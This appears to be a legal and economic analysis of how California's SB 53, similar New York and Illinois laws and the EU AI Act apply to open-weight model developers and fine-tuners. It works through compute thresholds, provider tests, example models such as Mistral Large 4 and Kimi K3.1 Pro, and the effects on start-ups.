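Few of the developer's duties after release depend on controlling copies of the model. The framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights only, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a summary for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it isn't late in reporting misuse it never heard about. That makes the duty feasible, but it also means the state will learn less about open models than about closed ones.

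Before the bill passed, *Out of Control* objected that it required a new transparency report for any substantially modified version of a model without specifying whose modifications counted. The enacted law places this duty on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, which suggests that someone else's changes do not oblige the original developer to publish anything.

On the better reading of California's SB 53, a start-up that does a little further training on a large open-weight model does not become a frontier developer and has no duties under the law. SB 53 adds later training to a model's total, so if the start-up downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^22, the total is above the threshold of 10^26. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the start-up has used only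 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The New York and Illinois definitions follow California's.

Cautious legal advice may still create work for fine-tuners. JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, tells organisations to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute. For a start-up with one downloaded model, this takes an afternoon if the original developer has disclosed its compute figure.

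### The EU exemption and where it ends

The EU exempts open-weight developers from some obligations if their models fall below the systemic-risk threshold. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), an exempt developer does not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because the weights reveal little about either.

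To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. Research-only licences do not qualify, and neither do licences that require very popular services to ask for separate permission. The developer may sell optional support, but it may not charge for commercial use or collect users' personal data as a condition of access, except strictly for security. It may prohibit particularly dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate.

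Once a model is in the upper tier, normally above 10^25 operations, the developer loses the whole exemption and must provide the documents and meet that tier's duties. The Commission expects the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks continuously for as long as the model is in use. An open-weight model could still be in use years after the developer has stopped offering it. The Commission can also ask for a recall, which would remove the official download but not existing copies.

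The guidelines call for measures that are effective and proportionate, so the Commission need not demand measures that a developer can't carry out. An open-weight developer can do most of its risk reduction before release, by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, or offering the model as a service first. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's code of practice recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. After release, the developer of a closed model can still fix problems that evaluators find, but an open-weight developer can no longer fix every copy.

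### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Commission treats a fine-tuner as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is:

Fine-tuning compute > one third of the original model's training compute

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a start-up that fine-tunes it with 10^22 operations, at a rental cost of about $14,000, uses 0.03 per cent of that amount and does not become a provider. A company that fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, for about $17 million, uses 40 per cent and does become one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says fine-tuners will become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

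A new provider normally has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original is a model with systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to be one too. The company that spent $17 million would have to notify the Commission and take on the upper tier's duties.

The test can become much stricter if the fine-tuner neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute. The limit is then a third of the compute threshold for the original model's tier, which is 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other models. If a developer trains a model below the systemic-risk tier with 6 × 10^24 operations and discloses that figure, a fine-tuner can use 2 × 10^24 operations, worth about $2.8 million, before becoming a provider. If the developer keeps the figure secret, the limit may fall to about $46,000 worth of computing. A start-up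 could easily spend that much, so it could become a provider under the law because the original developer withheld the figure.

| Who adds training | Original compute | Added compute | EU: new provider? | California: frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 3 × 10^25 | 10^22 | No (0.03%) | No |
| Company | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes (40%) | No, since the total is 4.2 × 10^25 |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | 10^22 | No (0.005%) | Probably not, since it used only 10^22 itself |
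| Company | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No (22%) | Probably not, although the total is 1.1 × 10^26 |
| The original developer | 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No, it is already the provider | Yes |

In the fourth row, a model crosses California's threshold, but probably nobody becomes a frontier developer. Measuring compute also misses the modifications that matter most for safety, because removing a model's refusals takes far less training than teaching it new abilities. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the EU could in principle treat a dangerous modification that uses little compute as a significant change, but it would have difficulty enforcing that against an anonymous person.

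### Four developers in December 2026

Mistral, a French company, published the weights of Large 4 in late October. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. That allows an estimate:

Training compute = 4,000 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × useful operations per second

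At the speeds used earlier for Nvidia's B200, the result is 1.9 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers and 3.7 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, which would raise the range to between 2.5 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 if it used all the chips. Large 4 is therefore probably in the EU's upper tier and below the American states' threshold. Neither classification depends on Mistral's revenue.

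Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It has 1.1 trillion parameters, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), but that figure does not reveal the training compute, which is unknown. A common approximation is:

Training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model learns from, and active parameters are those it uses for each token. If Ergo had 50 billion active parameters, it would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens and California's after about 330 trillion. Amazon's revenue is far above $500 million, so the states' full duties would apply to it if Ergo's training took more than 10^26 operations.

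The Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with 3 trillion parameters. Both California and the EU would add the compute used in the later training to that of the original run, but neither total is known. Being in China doesn't exempt Moonshot, because the EU's rules apply to a model that anyone in the EU can download, and SB 53 has no clause limiting it to Californian companies. A penalty would be harder to collect from a company with few assets in California.

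Universities and public laboratories publish models too. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the same formula took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is between the EU's basic and upper thresholds, so the open-source exemption is available. The basic duties may not apply, because they cover only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. If they do apply, the provider of a jointly developed model is usually the project's coordinator.

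| Developer and model | Training compute | State frontier laws | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Ergo | Unknown | Full duties if above 10^26 | Upper tier if above 10^25 |
| Mistral, Large 4 | Estimated at 2–5 × 10^25 | None for this model | Probably upper tier, with no exemption |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | Unknown | Lighter duties if above 10^26; full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million | Upper tier if above 10^25 |
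| Swiss institutions, Apertus | Estimated at 6 × 10^24 | None | At most a copyright policy and training summary |

A university that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would be better off in New York than in California, because only New York exempts academic research. A large American university with hospitals can take in well over $500 million a year, which might put it in California's upper tier. Few universities will cross 10^26 operations soon, since the computing alone costs about $139 million.

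### If a sponsor stops releasing

A law can harm start-ups that download a free model even if it doesn't apply to them. The company that pays for the model decides whether to release it by comparing its own gain, such as more cloud customers or easier recruitment, with the cost the law adds. It has no reason to count what the start-ups save.

Suppose 1,000 start-ups each save $50,000 a year by using a free model, and its sponsor gains $5 million a year from their use of it. The sponsor would still benefit from releasing the model if compliance cost $1.5 million, but would stop releasing it if compliance and legal risk together cost $6 million. The start-ups could then lose up to $50 million a year, or less if they could switch to another free model. They would also keep the version they had already downloaded, whereas customers of a closed service can lose access overnight.

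European start-ups also risk taking on a provider's duties for models they did not train. If a developer clearly and unequivocally excludes the EU from its licence, it avoids becoming a provider there. The Commission's guidelines then treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. A firm of ten people could therefore have to document a training process it never saw. Meta's plan in 2024 to keep its multimodal Llama model out of the EU shows that such exclusions can happen, although the cause in that case was privacy law.

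Companies have continued to release open-weight models under the current laws. When Amazon (2026) announced Ergo, 11 months after SB 53 took effect and four months after EU enforcement began, it compared the model with six other open-weight models, including Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam. This is good evidence against the prediction that such laws would end open releases. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect, because we can't observe the models that companies decided not to release. Some of these models are also below California's threshold, so their release isn't evidence about the effect of SB 53, and the laws in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect.

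Developers may change their licences before they stop releasing model weights. Mistral (2025) published Large 3 under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that permits almost any use, but planned a custom licence for Large 4. Amazon's Ergo also has its own licence, which Amazon calls an open-weight licence. Both companies may simply want to stop competitors from profiting from their work. But EU law rewards a free licence with an exemption only below its upper threshold, and developers above it have the same duties under any licence.

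### Equal duties for equal capability

A model that can help somebody build a weapon is at least as dangerous when anyone can download it for free, because its safeguards are easier to remove and nobody monitors how people use it. Exempting open-weight frontier models would also let a developer avoid the law by publishing its model's weights.

The best open-weight models are now close to closed ones in capability. Franzen reports that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index that combines many tests. In Amazon's comparison, it also led on a software engineering test, with 77.9 per cent against 71.2. But on a test of scientific work it scored 35.7 per cent against 67.9. Whether two models are equally capable therefore depends on which ability a law is meant to address.

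For catastrophic risk, hacking is more relevant than software engineering. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights, which the company says reduced the model's hacking skills. Mistral relied partly on refusals, and measured that Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests. Refusals protect less in an open model because users can train them away. But Mistral argues that defenders need models they control, since a closed provider may refuse legitimate security work.

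It is reasonable to give open-weight and closed developers the same duties before release, including testing, publishing a framework and disclosing the results. After release, the same duty can affect them very differently. A requirement to be able to withdraw every copy would require almost no work from a closed developer but would prohibit open release. A better rule would set the same limit on risk for both and let each developer show how it stays within that limit. An open-weight developer would then need stronger evidence before release. If it couldn't provide that evidence, the law would deliberately block the release of the weights, and start-ups would lose the benefit of using them in exchange for safety.

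### Which GDPR effects reappear

The closest parallel is with the GDPR's restrictions on the product. Developers cannot recall published weights by spending more on compliance, just as the Spanish company could not recover its lost contacts that way. A law that required developers to recall or monitor every copy would therefore stop open releases by Amazon as well as by start-ups. SB 53 does not have this effect. Whether EU law does depends on how the Commission applies the duty to keep reducing risk after release.

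Fixed costs matter mainly in Europe. Renting the chips for the first two months of training Mistral's Large 4 would cost about $23 million at $4 per chip-hour, so compliance costs of about €1 million would add roughly 5 per cent. Mistral can probably afford that. A public laboratory that crossed 10^25 operations would lose the exemption and have to pay for compliance without any sales revenue, unless its release fell outside the Act as non-commercial.

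The EU's AI rules could also push firms towards large suppliers, as the GDPR did. A European start-up that fears becoming the provider of somebody else's model has reason to choose one whose developer accepts the EU's duties and discloses its training compute, even if another model suits it better.

Findings on the GDPR's costs mostly don't apply to ordinary fine-tuners. The GDPR applied almost in full to a business with twenty employees. A start-up that spends $14,000 adapting a published model will rarely become a provider in the EU and probably has no duties under the three states' frontier laws, though it may have other duties if it sells the adapted model for hiring or lending.
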